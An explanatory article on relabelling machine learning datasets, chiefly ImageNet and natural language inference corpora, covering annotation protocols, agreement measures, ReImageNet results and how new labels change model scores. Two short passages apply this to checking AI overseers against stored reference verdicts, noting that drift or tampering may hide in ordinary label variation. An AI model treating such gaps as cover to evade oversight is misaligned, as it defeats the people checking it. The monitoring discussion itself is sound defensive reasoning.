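# What Relabelling Machine Learning Datasets Reveals About the Stability of Human Labels

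## How labels are made, and what relabelling a dataset can show

Researchers train and test machine learning models on datasets, which are large collections of items such as photographs, sentences or reviews, each with a label meant to give the right answer. People called annotators assign most of these labels. The one answer that a dataset publishes for an item is its gold label. Gold labels, including mistaken ones, tend to stay in use for years. Several research groups have collected new labels for items in well-known datasets. This is called re-annotation or relabelling. The new labels often differ from the old ones, and it isn't obvious what to conclude from the differences.

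ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and the score on its 50,000 validation images is the most widely reported in image recognition. One of its photographs shows a snake with the gold label "Saharan horned viper". *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) changed the label to "sidewinder". The two species evolved separately to look alike, and a non-expert can hardly tell them apart. The team therefore ran a reverse image search, which traced the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah and confirmed that the old label was wrong.

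Most labels are changed without a biologist's help. On another photograph, the same team replaced "pier", which it considered an obvious mistake, with "suspension bridge" and "cliff". On a third, with the gold label "barbershop", it kept the label and added a television, a vase and two kinds of clock, all of them in the picture. A count of items whose labels changed would include both the snake and the barbershop, although the original barbershop label was correct.

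The difference matters beyond benchmark scores, because it affects how we can check overseers, the people or AI systems that judge the outputs or conduct of AI systems. One way to check an overseer is to store earlier human judgments (reference verdicts) and measure how far its later judgments depart from them. The gap should grow if the overseer drifts or someone tampers with it. But if fresh human judges, given the same items, would also depart from the stored verdicts in one case out of ten, a gap of that size is weak evidence against the overseer. Nobody designed the relabelling studies to test this use, and people dispute whether a fixed baseline is a good idea at all, so anything the studies imply about it is an inference. They do show how often people who re-examine old verdicts reach different ones, and sometimes why.

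### Where the original labels came from

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet got its labels. Its builders took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, and searched for each class's synonyms on several image search engines. To find more pictures, they added words from the broader class (so "whippet" also became "whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw the candidate pictures next to a definition of the class and answered whether each one contained an object of that class. The builders encouraged workers to accept pictures even if the scene was cluttered or the object was partly hidden.

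The number of votes a picture needed varied by class. A candidate for the "Burmese cat" class might need five votes, and a candidate for "cat" far fewer. The builders had at least ten people vote on a sample of pictures from each class, then estimated how much confidence each pattern of votes deserved. People voted on each remaining picture until the confidence passed a set threshold.

So ImageNet annotators only had to accept or reject a proposed label, not work out what a picture showed. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016), a survey of such methods, explains that checking a single concept is much cheaper than annotating an image from scratch. But Volkov and colleagues observe that the search query typically determines the gold label, which often names something other than the most prominent object. Presumably the viper got its label because a search for horned vipers returned a picture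 of something that looked like one, and people who were not snake experts accepted it.

Russakovsky and colleagues, who built the dataset, checked 1,500 of its test images and found 5 errors, so 99.7% of those labels were correct. Volkov and colleagues judge about 12% of the validation labels incorrect. The builders had split one pool of pictures at random into the validation and test sets, so chance can't explain a gap between 0.3% and 12%. The two teams must have checked differently. The builders' procedure was to start from a label and check whether the picture fit it. The later team started from the picture and decided which labels fit, and it rewrote some class definitions along the way. We can't tell from the two error rates alone how much of the gap comes from the new approach and how much from mistakes that the builders missed.

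Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another sentence, the hypothesis, true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which has 570,152 sentence pairs. A worker read the caption of a photograph, without seeing the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The label therefore came first, and the worker wrote a sentence to fit it.

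For about 10% of the pairs, four more workers then read the pair and chose a label. The gold label was the one with at least three of the five votes, counting the writer's. About 2% of these pairs had no such majority, and Bowman and colleagues left them out of training and evaluation. In another 6.8%, the majority chose a different label from the writer's. The other nine-tenths of the corpus has only the writer's label. If those pairs resemble the ones that were voted on, roughly one in eleven of their labels would fail to win a majority.

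*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced a successor, MultiNLI, built in the same way. It has 433,000 pairs from ten kinds of text, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. Only the development and test pairs got the four extra votes. The researchers also labelled 1% of those pairs themselves and paid a $1 bonus whenever a worker's label matched theirs. The bonus encourages careful reading, but it may also encourage workers to guess what the researchers think.

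The writing procedure also left clues to the labels in the sentences. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed that a simple classifier given only the hypothesis predicted the right label for about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, compared with about a third for guessing. The clues included negation and vague wording. They remain when these corpora are relabelled, because relabelling leaves the sentences unchanged.

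In sentiment datasets the label often comes from the author of the text. The *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* contains 50,000 labelled IMDb reviews. According to its README, a review is negative if its score is 4 or less out of 10 and positive if it is 7 or more, and reviews with scores in between are left out. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describe star ratings being used the same way for Amazon product reviews. Other researchers pay readers to judge the text. Borgholt, Simonsen and Hovy (2015), in *The Rating Game*, object that the field treats the two kinds of label as interchangeable. Reviewers rate a film they have seen, while readers judge a few paragraphs about it, so relabelling IMDb reviews by asking readers changes the question.

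### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that people can agree by luck, especially when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would match if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they do now. Suppose they label 100 items yes or no, agree on 80, and each say yes 70 times. By chance, both would say yes on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the items and both no on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

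If each annotator instead says yes 90 times and raw agreement stays at 80%, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to about −0.11. All 80 agreements are then on yes.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of annotators, can handle missing labels, and lets the researcher choose how much each kind of mismatch counts. If every mismatch counts the same, alpha is close to kappa (0.53 in the first example above). On a rating scale, a mismatch between 7 and 8 can count far less than one between 1 and 10.

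This choice can greatly change how reliable the labels look. Borgholt and colleagues had annotators rate film reviews from 1 to 10. Their trained annotators reached an alpha of 0.67 and a kappa of 0.34, and their crowd workers an alpha of 0.52 and a kappa of 0.09. A reader who saw only the 0.09 would think the crowd workers were close to guessing. Borgholt and colleagues attribute the low kappas to an assumption that all ratings are equally common, but kappa makes no such assumption, as the calculation above shows. The more likely reason is that plain kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious, so ratings of 7 and 8 count as much as ratings of 1 and 10.

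Annotators match a gold label chosen by majority vote more often than they match each other. In SNLI, individual votes match the gold label 89.0% of the time, but each vote helped choose that label. Bowman and colleagues also report a Fleiss kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, of 0.70. With three labels about equally common, that means two annotators agree roughly 80% of the time. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a smiling costumed woman holding an umbrella, and the hypothesis describes a happy woman in a fairy costume holding an umbrella. Three workers chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. Three of the five votes match the gold label, but only three of the ten possible pairs of workers match each other.

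None of these measures can show that a label is right. Two people who both mistake a sidewinder for a horned viper agree perfectly. Similarly, Volkov and colleagues point out that majority votes reduce random errors but leave the biases that annotators share.

### Why a label changes

One explanation is that the old label was an error, which its own annotator or a careful reviewer would withdraw as invalid. The snake is an example.

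Annotators can also label an item differently because it has several defensible answers. The current name for this, human label variation, comes from Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). She argues that a single gold label makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird. It makes much less sense when someone who is asked if everything is ok replies that they are only mad at their agent, and the annotator must mark the reply as a yes or a no. She defines human label variation as plausible variation in labels, which can come from an ambiguous item, an unsure annotator, genuine disagreement, or more than one option being correct. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter implies that the views can't all hold. She treats errors separately, as the result of things like slips of attention.

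When annotators have good reasons to disagree, a gold label can change even if nobody made a mistake. Suppose that 60% of possible annotators would call a pair neutral and 40% would call it entailment. The majority of a random panel of five will then choose entailment about 32% of the time, and two such panels will produce different gold labels about 43% of the time. If a dataset includes only the gold labels, users can't tell such an item from one with a unanimous vote, which is one reason Plank urges researchers to publish the individual votes.

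The labelling protocol may also have changed. The protocol is everything that shapes a label apart from the item, including the question, the options, the instructions, the interface, the choice of annotators and the rule for combining votes. Volkov and colleagues changed theirs during their own project. They first asked annotators to label every visible object, but found that the result depended on how far each person zoomed in on objects a few dozen pixels wide. They then asked only for objects that stand out on first viewing, which changed the correct labels for the same pictures.

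In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), workers used a new protocol to rejudge sentiment labels that Northcutt and colleagues had flagged as suspect. Agreement between workers, measured by Fleiss's kappa, rose from 0.131 to 0.464 on the IMDb reviews and from 0.014 to 0.556 on the Amazon reviews. Much of the disagreement that had seemed to come from ambiguous text apparently came from a poor way of asking.

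Finally, the judge may have changed. The same person may answer the same question about the same item differently on a later day because they are tired, have learned something, or have become stricter. Borgholt and colleagues cite Pang and Lee's 2005 observation that film reviewers are not consistent even with themselves.

These explanations overlap. Bowman and colleagues discuss the sentences "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", which contradict each other if they describe the same event and are neutral if they don't. Both labels are defensible unless the instructions tell annotators which assumption to make, in which case one of them is an error. Whether a label counts as variation or as a mistake can therefore depend on the protocol, and Plank herself lists separating errors from real variation as an open problem.

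### What each kind of study can detect

Relabelling studies come in five main designs, and each can pick up some of these explanations and not others.

| Design | Old label was an error | Several defensible answers | Protocol changed | Judge changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full relabelling | Partly | Yes, if items can carry several labels | No, mixed in with the rest | No |
| Altered question | No | Partly | Yes | No |
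| Check of disputed labels | Yes, among the flagged items | Partly | No | No |
| Many votes per item | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Same person asked again | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |

Full relabelling, as done by Volkov and colleagues, covers every item and so gives a rate for the whole dataset. If the new scheme allows several labels per item, it also reveals cases like the barbershop. But the annotators, tools and definitions all change at once. When the old label is missing from the new set, only outside evidence, such as the biologist in Utah, can show whether someone made a mistake or the rules changed.

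Researchers can avoid that confusion by changing the question. They keep the items and the kind of annotator fixed, change one part of the protocol, and attribute the difference in labels to that part. They learn how sensitive the labels are to the change, but not which version of the question gives the right labels.

The cheapest way to find label errors is to have people review only the labels that are unlikely according to a model. Northcutt and colleagues had workers choose between the old label, the model's label, both or neither, which separates mistakes from pictures with two right answers. In *Sentiment analysis is not solved!* (2019), researchers reread sentences that classifiers had got wrong and labelled them without regard to the gold label. Such a check misses every error that both the model and the original annotators made, so its count of errors is a minimum. The reviewers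 can be wrong too. One ImageNet picture showed a camel spider. The gold label "tick" and the model's label "scorpion" were both wrong, and the workers also got it wrong.

Collecting many votes per item shows how opinions divide. A label that two people in a hundred choose may well be a mistake, while a 60 to 40 split that recurs in a second sample probably isn't due to mistakes. But vague instructions can also produce a stable split, and the votes alone can't show whether they did.

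Disagreement among a hundred people also doesn't show whether each of them would give the same answer next month. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people again, under the same protocol, after enough time for them to forget their first answers. Comparing the disagreement between people with how often each person changes their own answer helps separate items on which people hold firm but opposed views from items on which everybody wavers.

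## New labels for the whole ImageNet validation set

By 2020 the best image classifiers matched ImageNet's gold label on about 88% of the validation photographs. Further gains could mean better recognition, or only a closer fit to quirks in the labels. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels to find out, in *Are we done with ImageNet?* Other teams have since relabelled all or part of the set, most recently in August 2026, and each round has reversed some earlier judgements.

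### Models propose labels and people judge them

People can't keep 1,000 classes in mind while looking at a photograph, so ImageNet's builders asked about one class at a time. Beyer and colleagues instead used image classifiers to shortlist labels for each photograph. They began with 19 models and listed each model's top prediction, the original label, and any other predictions a model made with high confidence. Five computer vision experts labelled 256 photographs by hand, and the team used these photographs to find a smaller group of models that would miss few of the experts' labels. The six models they chose covered 97.1% of those labels and cut the list from an average of 13 candidates per photograph to 7.4. Only 28.3% of the candidates were right, so people still had to reject most of them.

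If all the models agreed with the original label, the team kept it without human review, as happened for 25,111 of the 50,000 photographs. Five crowd workers saw each of the others with up to eight candidate labels. For each label, they answered yes if they were 95% sure that the object was there, no if they were 95% sure that it wasn't, and maybe otherwise. The team combined the answers with a statistical method that estimates how often each worker makes mistakes. The result, called ReaL (for "Reassessed Labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs and none for the other 3,163. The original label was among the new ones for about 90% of the photographs that had any.

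The procedure favoured the old labels in two ways. The models had learned from ImageNet's training labels, so they could all agree on a mistake common to the training and validation sets, leaving it uncorrected. And for animals, the team counted the original label as a sixth vote, because crowd workers often can't tell species apart. In a follow-up, people reviewed model answers that counted as mistakes under the old or the new labels. The team concluded that ReaL had removed more than half of the labelling mistakes, but was about as good as the old labels for classes that only an expert can distinguish.

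In the same year, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues used experts instead of crowd workers in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Shankar's team gathered the predictions of about 70 models on 20,000 validation photographs, and three experts decided whether each distinct prediction fit the photograph. Roughly a fifth of the photographs had more than one valid label. The team wrote its guide to the classes only after this first review, so some of its labels conflict with the guide.

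### Experts reread the remaining mistakes

Vasudevan and colleagues then asked how many of the mistakes models still made under those labels were real mistakes. One large classifier gave an answer outside the accepted set for 676 of the 20,000 photographs. The 2020 experts had never judged 221 of these answers, because no earlier model had given them. One was "bagel", for a photograph of an unbaked bagel labelled "dough".

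Five of the researchers judged all 221 cases and discussed every one they disagreed on. Quite often one reviewer had found evidence that the other four had missed. The model labelled one photograph as a taxi, although only the yellow paint suggested one. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was in, and found pictures of that city's taxis with the same car model and licence plate design. They decided that in 140 of the 221 cases the model was right or the old label was wrong.

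That left 536 apparent mistakes. The panel reviewed them all again and withdrew another 158. In total, 298 of the original 676 (44%) stopped counting as mistakes, because the model was right, the case was unclear or the gold label was faulty. The 2020 experts had rejected the model's prediction in 455 of the 536 cases, and the new panel had just rejected it in the other 81. At least 77 of the 158 reversals therefore went against the earlier experts, even if the panel changed its mind about all 81 of its own rejections.

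These reversals come from the most doubtful cases, so they don't give a reversal rate for the whole set. The panel reviewed only photographs on which the model disagreed with the labels, so the model's score could only go up (it rose from 96.3% to 97.9%). Nobody reviewed a photograph with a wrong gold label if every model had repeated that label.

The team also rediscovered that 797 validation photographs appear in the training set, pixel for pixel, and noticed that every copy has a different label there. These copies can't give a disagreement rate either, because ImageNet's builders evidently removed duplicates within a class and missed those between classes, so only copies with different labels survived. But they do show that when ImageNet's process gave one photograph two different labels, the second was usually defensible too. For 331 of the copies, the team had a list of valid labels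 for the original, and the copy's label was on that list in 219 cases (66%).

### How far the relabellings agree

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, compared the earlier relabellings image by image. Of the validation photographs, 57.2% had been reviewed in more than one study. The studies gave identical labels to about 58% of these, or 33% of the whole set. Where they agreed, the original label was correct nearly 94% of the time.

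Part of the disagreement comes from how the team made the comparison. The team included the crowd verdicts that Northcutt and colleagues had collected on suspect labels, which are hard cases, and accepted those verdicts only if all five workers agreed, whereas Northcutt and colleagues had required three.

Kisel and colleagues mostly blame the class definitions, which each team interpreted differently. In American English, for example, "weasel" can cover the whole family, including minks and polecats, which have their own ImageNet classes. Kisel's team hired an expert to relabel four such classes. The original label was correct for 68% of the "mink" photographs, 44% of "weasel", 32% of "polecat" and 2% of "black-footed ferret" (one photograph out of 50). Most of the supposed black-footed ferrets were domestic ferrets, for which ImageNet has no class. Even the expert called 30% of the mink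 photographs ambiguous, because the animal was too far away or its distinguishing features were hidden.

All the validation photographs in the "canoe" class show kayaks, and ImageNet has no kayak class. We could count this as 50 label errors or as one class with a misleading name.

### ReImageNet

Volkov and colleagues had to settle such questions for ReImageNet, their August 2026 relabelling of all 50,000 validation photographs. The project page of the Visual Recognition Group at CTU Prague, *Aiming for Perfect ImageNet-1K*, lists the relabelling and the 2024 critique as parts of one effort, so neither is an independent check on the other.

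The team recruited seven annotators and trained them in-house. They were 16 to 50 years old and came from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia. None was an expert on the hard animal classes, though the group included dog and car enthusiasts. One lead annotator stayed for the whole project. The annotators worked on related classes together, typically about seven at a time. For each photograph, they could see the 20 classes that a model ranked as most likely, with example pictures. For wildlife, they also consulted iNaturalist, a site with expert-verified photographs.

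Before labelling a class, an annotator looked through its photographs and wrote a working definition in a shared table. If the name didn't fit the photographs, the team usually changed the name so that it could keep as many of them as possible. For example, WordNet defines the class "ear, spike, capitulum" as a spike of grain, but nearly all the photographs show corn. Most of that class could count as mislabelled under WordNet's definition, but the same labels are correct under a definition written to fit the photographs. A team that kept the original definitions would therefore probably have found more errors.

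Volkov and colleagues report that they were wrong to expect that they could fix their guidelines in advance, using the problems they already knew about, and that trained annotators who talked to each other constantly would produce reliable labels. New questions kept coming up in the group chat, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. The team answered them by adding tags for toys and drawings, for reflections, and for objects that people can identify only by reading text. It also kept revising the definitions during the work, so the annotators labelled some photographs under older rules than others.

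When the team published, the annotators were still going through the photographs a second time, using the final guidelines and suggestions from stronger models. The team expects only minor changes, but the figures below are provisional. It also gave the same photographs to several annotators, mostly without telling them, to check their consistency. It published no agreement rates, so we don't know how often two of the seven annotators would have chosen the same labels.

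At this stage, the team also dropped its rule to label every visible object and labelled only those that people notice immediately. The old rule had required labels for a minivan and its wheels far below in a photograph of a balloon, and for a passer-by's T-shirt and sock in a photograph of a fountain. People can recognise such objects only from their surroundings, and there is no natural point to stop looking for them.

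The outcome for the 50,000 photographs, calculated from Volkov and colleagues' image counts, was as follows.

| Outcome for the original label | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It is the only valid label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| It is valid, and so are others | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| It is wrong, and one other label is valid | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| It is wrong, and several other labels are valid | 1,387 | 2.8% |
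| It is wrong, and no ImageNet class fits | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The team reports that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect, which is the sum of the last three rows (2,763 + 1,387 + 1,886 = 6,036, or 12.1%). This includes the 3.8% of photographs with no valid class. The share of photographs with several valid labels is 33.3% (15,279 + 1,387 = 16,666).

How stable the old labels look depends on the criterion. About 88% still correctly describe the photograph, but just 57% are still the only correct label.

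### Why the counts differ

Earlier teams found that a far smaller share of photographs had several valid labels. Northcutt and colleagues reported 11.0%, ReaL 14.9%, Shankar and colleagues 18.3%, and a 2020 study by Tsipras and colleagues 21.6%. These rates cover different sets of photographs. The 11.0% is a share of 5,440 photographs with suspect labels, the 18.3% is a share of 20,000 photographs, and the 21.6% is a share of 10,000.

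ReaL's 14.9% is the share of all 50,000 images with more than one label, but crowd workers saw only half of them, and the other half count as having one label. Among the images that crowd workers saw, Beyer and colleagues put the rate at about 29%, which is close to ReImageNet's 33.3%. If all the models had answered "barbershop" for the barbershop photograph, crowd workers would not have seen it and could not have added "vase" as a label.

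The teams also treated overlapping classes differently. ImageNet has both a "sunglass" and a "sunglasses" class, which in practice show the same thing. ReaL could give a photograph both labels, which made it multi-label. Volkov and colleagues chose one of the two and accepted either when they scored models. But they automatically added the broader class wherever one existed, so every agaric is also labelled a mushroom. They attribute their high multi-label rate of 33.3% to their "originally exhaustive labeling approach", which they later gave up. The rate may therefore fall if the verification pass removes the smallest objects.

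The teams disagree about errors as well. These shares come from counts that Volkov and colleagues give for each set.

| Relabelling | Photographs | Original label replaced | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL (crowd workers) | 50,000 | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| Shankar and colleagues (experts) | 20,000 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| ReImageNet (trained annotators) | 50,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |

Shankar's experts replaced far fewer labels than the others did. Their 20,000 photographs were spread evenly over the classes, so the choice of photographs is unlikely to explain the difference. "No valid label" also has different meanings. In ReaL it means that no candidate won enough support from the crowd workers, while in ReImageNet it means that an annotator decided no ImageNet class was present. Northcutt and colleagues' error rate for ImageNet is 5.83% according to Vasudevan and colleagues but about 20% according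 to Kisel and colleagues.

ReaL and ReImageNet replaced similar shares of the original labels, but they often differ in which labels they replaced and what they replaced them with. On 3,583 photographs, ReaL replaced the original label with a single different one. The predictions of a classifier called EVA-02 match ReaL's labels on 30% of these photographs and ReImageNet's on 71%. Since the predictions are the same in both comparisons, the two sets of labels must differ on at least two in five of these photographs.

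### What the new labels do to model scores

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 48,114 photographs with a valid class, first against the original label and then against the new ones. They counted an answer as correct if it matched any of the photograph's valid labels. This test is more lenient than the usual one, so the new scores aren't comparable with the accuracies published over the past decade.

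The models fall into three types. Multimodal language models, such as GPT-5.4, describe an image in words, which the team matched to the nearest class name. Vision-language models, such as SigLIP 2, compare the image directly with the written class names. The others use the labels from ImageNet's training set. EfficientNetV2 and EVA-02 trained on those labels, while DINOv3 learned without labels to represent images and classifies a new image by finding the training images most like it. The last column below is the gain as a share of the errors each model made under the old labels.

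| Model | Old labels | New labels | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (multimodal language model) | 70.95% | 77.04% | 6.09 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 (multimodal language model) | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 | 19% |
| Gemma 4 (multimodal language model) | 69.48% | 74.87% | 5.39 | 18% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version (vision-language) | 86.74% | 88.99% | 2.25 | 17% |
| DINOv3 (ImageNet training labels) | 86.49% | 87.69% | 1.20 | 9% |
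| EfficientNetV2 (ImageNet training labels) | 87.07% | 88.23% | 1.16 | 9% |
| EVA-02 (ImageNet training labels) | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 | 1% |

The multimodal language models gained 5 to 6 points, while EVA-02 gained almost nothing. Part of the difference is that a model that is wrong 30% of the time has more answers that new labels could change from wrong to right. As a share of their errors, the language models and SigLIP 2 gained about equally, and the models that use ImageNet's training labels gained half as much or less. EVA-02 still has the highest score.

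The gains also depend on how a team treats photographs that have no valid class. ReImageNet leaves them out, whereas an earlier relabelling of 625 classes by the same group counted any answer on them as correct and reported gains of up to 10.8 points.

The old labels have also affected other test sets, because many of these reuse ImageNet's classes or photographs. Volkov and colleagues took images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer and counted how often that answer conflicted with the label. It conflicted with the new ImageNet labels on 2% to 5% of such images, depending on the classes, and with the labels of six derived sets on 5% to 15%. The team attributes the excess to errors in the derived labels and treats it as a minimum estimate of those errors. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, which had the highest rate, because its builders used models to choose the pictures, so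 two models are more likely to share a wrong answer there than on ordinary photographs.

### Had the models learned the labels' quirks?

In 2020, Beyer and colleagues imagined a model that recognises everything in a photograph and names one of the valid labels at random. If a photograph shows a desktop computer, a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, such a model could only guess which of the four was the original label. It would match the original label on about 30% of the "desktop computer" photographs, whereas two of the best real models matched it on 71.1%. The team found the same pattern across 253 classes with overlapping or co-occurring objects, and concluded that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting biases in how its builders had labelled the photographs.

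But the comparison with a random choice can't settle this. If ImageNet's label is often the most prominent object, a model could also beat the random choice by naming that object, which wouldn't be a quirk. Volkov and colleagues observe that the label often names something else, but don't say how often.

The ReImageNet scores are better evidence. Under the old labels, SigLIP 2 scored 86.74% and DINOv3 86.49%. SigLIP 2, which works from class names, gained almost twice as much from the correction as DINOv3, which works from ImageNet's training labels. On photographs whose single valid label isn't the original one, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%, although EVA-02 scored far higher overall.

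EVA-02 matched the old label on about 43,940 photographs. The old label was the only valid one on at most 27,800 of these, and valid alongside others on at most 14,770. EVA-02 therefore repeated the old label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 photographs where the annotators replaced it, or about a third. Some of these matches must be visual confusions, since a sidewinder does look like a horned viper. But a model that learned from the training set would also have learned to label kayaks as canoes.

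So the models probably did learn some of the quirks, though nobody has measured how much of any model's score comes from them. An overseer trained on verdicts from the same source as the reference verdicts could likewise agree with them very well partly because it repeats their mistakes. This is an inference from image classifiers that nobody has tested on overseers.

### When a model disputes the new label

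The new labels aren't final either. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the Prague group took the photographs from its 625-class relabelling whose original label it had judged wrong. GPT-4o gave a valid answer that conflicted with the new label on about half of them (roughly 1,500). Annotators looked at these again. They saw the original label, the new label, and the answers of GPT-4o and a SigLIP 2 model, without knowing which was which.

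In about half of the disputed cases, the annotators replaced the new label with GPT-4o's answer or added that answer to it. Overall, they changed about a quarter of the group's own corrections on a second look. Some of those changes only added a label, and all of them involved photographs hard enough for the original label to be wrong, so the rate for ordinary photographs is probably much lower.

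The study had no comparison group that looked again without suggestions. An annotator who hesitates between two similar species may take the suggested one. Volkov and colleagues warn about this in ReImageNet, where annotators saw model predictions throughout. They write that the predictions, though anonymous and optional, "may still nudge annotators towards certain labels."

### A check outside ImageNet

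In September 2026, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues relabelled four object detection datasets (Pascal VOC, COCO, Cityscapes and KITTI) in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. Annotators for these datasets draw a box around each object and name its class. The datasets have between 7 and 80 classes each, such as cars and pedestrians, so few labels need expert knowledge.

The team kept the rule that Volkov and colleagues abandoned and asked annotators to mark every visible object. Because some people look harder than others, several annotators went over each image in turn, marking whatever the previous ones had missed. Others then drew the boxes, and at least 11 people chose a class for each one. The table gives the missing objects and wrong classes that the team found in the original labels, as a share of the original number of objects. The stricter count covers only objects at least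 40 pixels high whose class had at least 80% support.

| Dataset | Objects before | Objects after | Missing objects | Missing objects, stricter count | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 8.4% | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 44.1% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 57.4% | 2.4% | 2.6% |

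Annotators rarely changed an object's class. Previously unlabelled objects make up between 62% and 73% of the errors in each dataset, and most of the rest are boxes that fit their object badly. The share of objects counted as missing depends heavily on the counting rule. In KITTI, it falls from 57.4% to 2.4% when small and doubtful objects are excluded, and the original annotators had deliberately left some regions unlabelled. Three experts checked a sample and found that the new labels still missed between 3.8% of the objects (Cityscapes) and 11.6% (KITTI). Penquitt and colleagues report that detectors' scores change a good deal under the new labels, but their ranking stays largely the same.

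They also measured how much a suggested class biases annotators, a risk the Prague group warned about. Annotators normally saw a suggested class for each box, so the team collected answers without one for a small set of boxes and compared the two sets of answers. In Pascal VOC and for COCO's kitchen objects, people chose the suggested class more often when they could see it, but the effect was weak or absent in KITTI. A statistical correction removed up to about half of the bias. The bias may be stronger in ReImageNet, since its classes are much harder to tell apart, but the Prague group did not measure it.

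## Experiments that change the question put to annotators

The ImageNet relabellings changed many parts of the labelling protocol at once. Other researchers have deliberately varied the protocol to find out how much a label depends on the question annotators are asked.

### One class at a time, or several side by side

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) compared ImageNet's original yes-or-no question about one proposed class with a task in which workers chose among several labels. It used 10,000 validation photographs, ten from each class. For each photograph, the researchers pooled the original label with the top five predictions of ten models, which gave about 14 candidate labels. Crowd workers first judged each candidate separately, as in the original procedure. Usually fewer than five candidates per photograph were widely accepted. New workers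 then saw these side by side, chose one label for each distinct object, and named the main object.

When workers judged one class at a time, they accepted some other class at least as often as the ImageNet label for nearly 40% of the photographs. For more than 70%, they accepted another class at least half as often as the label. Some of these photographs show several objects, but workers often accepted as many as ten classes for a photograph in which they saw only one. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and someone shown a terrier with the definition of one breed will tend to say yes.

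Workers who saw the candidate labels side by side settled on far fewer labels for the main object. Part of this drop comes from the task design, which let each worker give only one label per object. But the team counted every label that at least two workers chose, so workers guessing among similar breeds would still have produced several. Seeing the alternatives apparently helped the workers agree.

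The original labels were therefore checked less strictly than the number of votes suggests. Workers could accept a wrong search result that looked similar as easily as a right one, which is probably what happened to the sidewinder. This doesn't mean that most labels are wrong. Models can tell apart some pairs of classes that workers confuse, and Tsipras and colleagues think this is probably because the search engines rarely mixed those classes up. For other pairs, no model did much better than chance, perhaps because the photographs of the two classes overlap.

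The experiment also helps show how often the ImageNet label names something other than the most prominent object, a question the ReImageNet scores left open. In nearly a third (650) of the 2,156 photographs that showed objects from several classes, most workers picked a main object that wasn't the ImageNet label. Models still predicted the ImageNet label for these photographs much more often than they would have by choosing randomly among the objects. For example, they could answer "pickelhaube" (a spiked German helmet) when people thought the main object was a military uniform. Prominence can't easily explain those answers, so this is better evidence that models had learned the labels' quirks than Beyer and colleagues' comparison with random choice.

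Overall, the workers' main label matched the original on about 80% of the photographs. The 650 photographs above account for only about a third of the mismatches. In most of the rest, the workers must have seen one object and given it a different name from the original label, and they may well be the ones who got the breed wrong.

### Repeating the original procedure

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's procedure as closely as they could to build a new test set, ImageNetV2. They wanted to know whether years of tuning against the same validation photographs had inflated the models' scores. They collected new Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period and showed them to crowd workers in grids of 48, with instructions taken from the originals. They also mixed in some of the original validation photographs for the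 new workers to rejudge.

A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it for its class. The original photographs averaged 71%. Recht's team used this measure to choose 10,000 new photographs in three ways.

| Rule for choosing the new photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original photographs | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
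| Take photographs with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers removed mislabelled pictures from all three sets by hand. Accuracy still varied by 14 points, depending on how readily workers had accepted the pictures.

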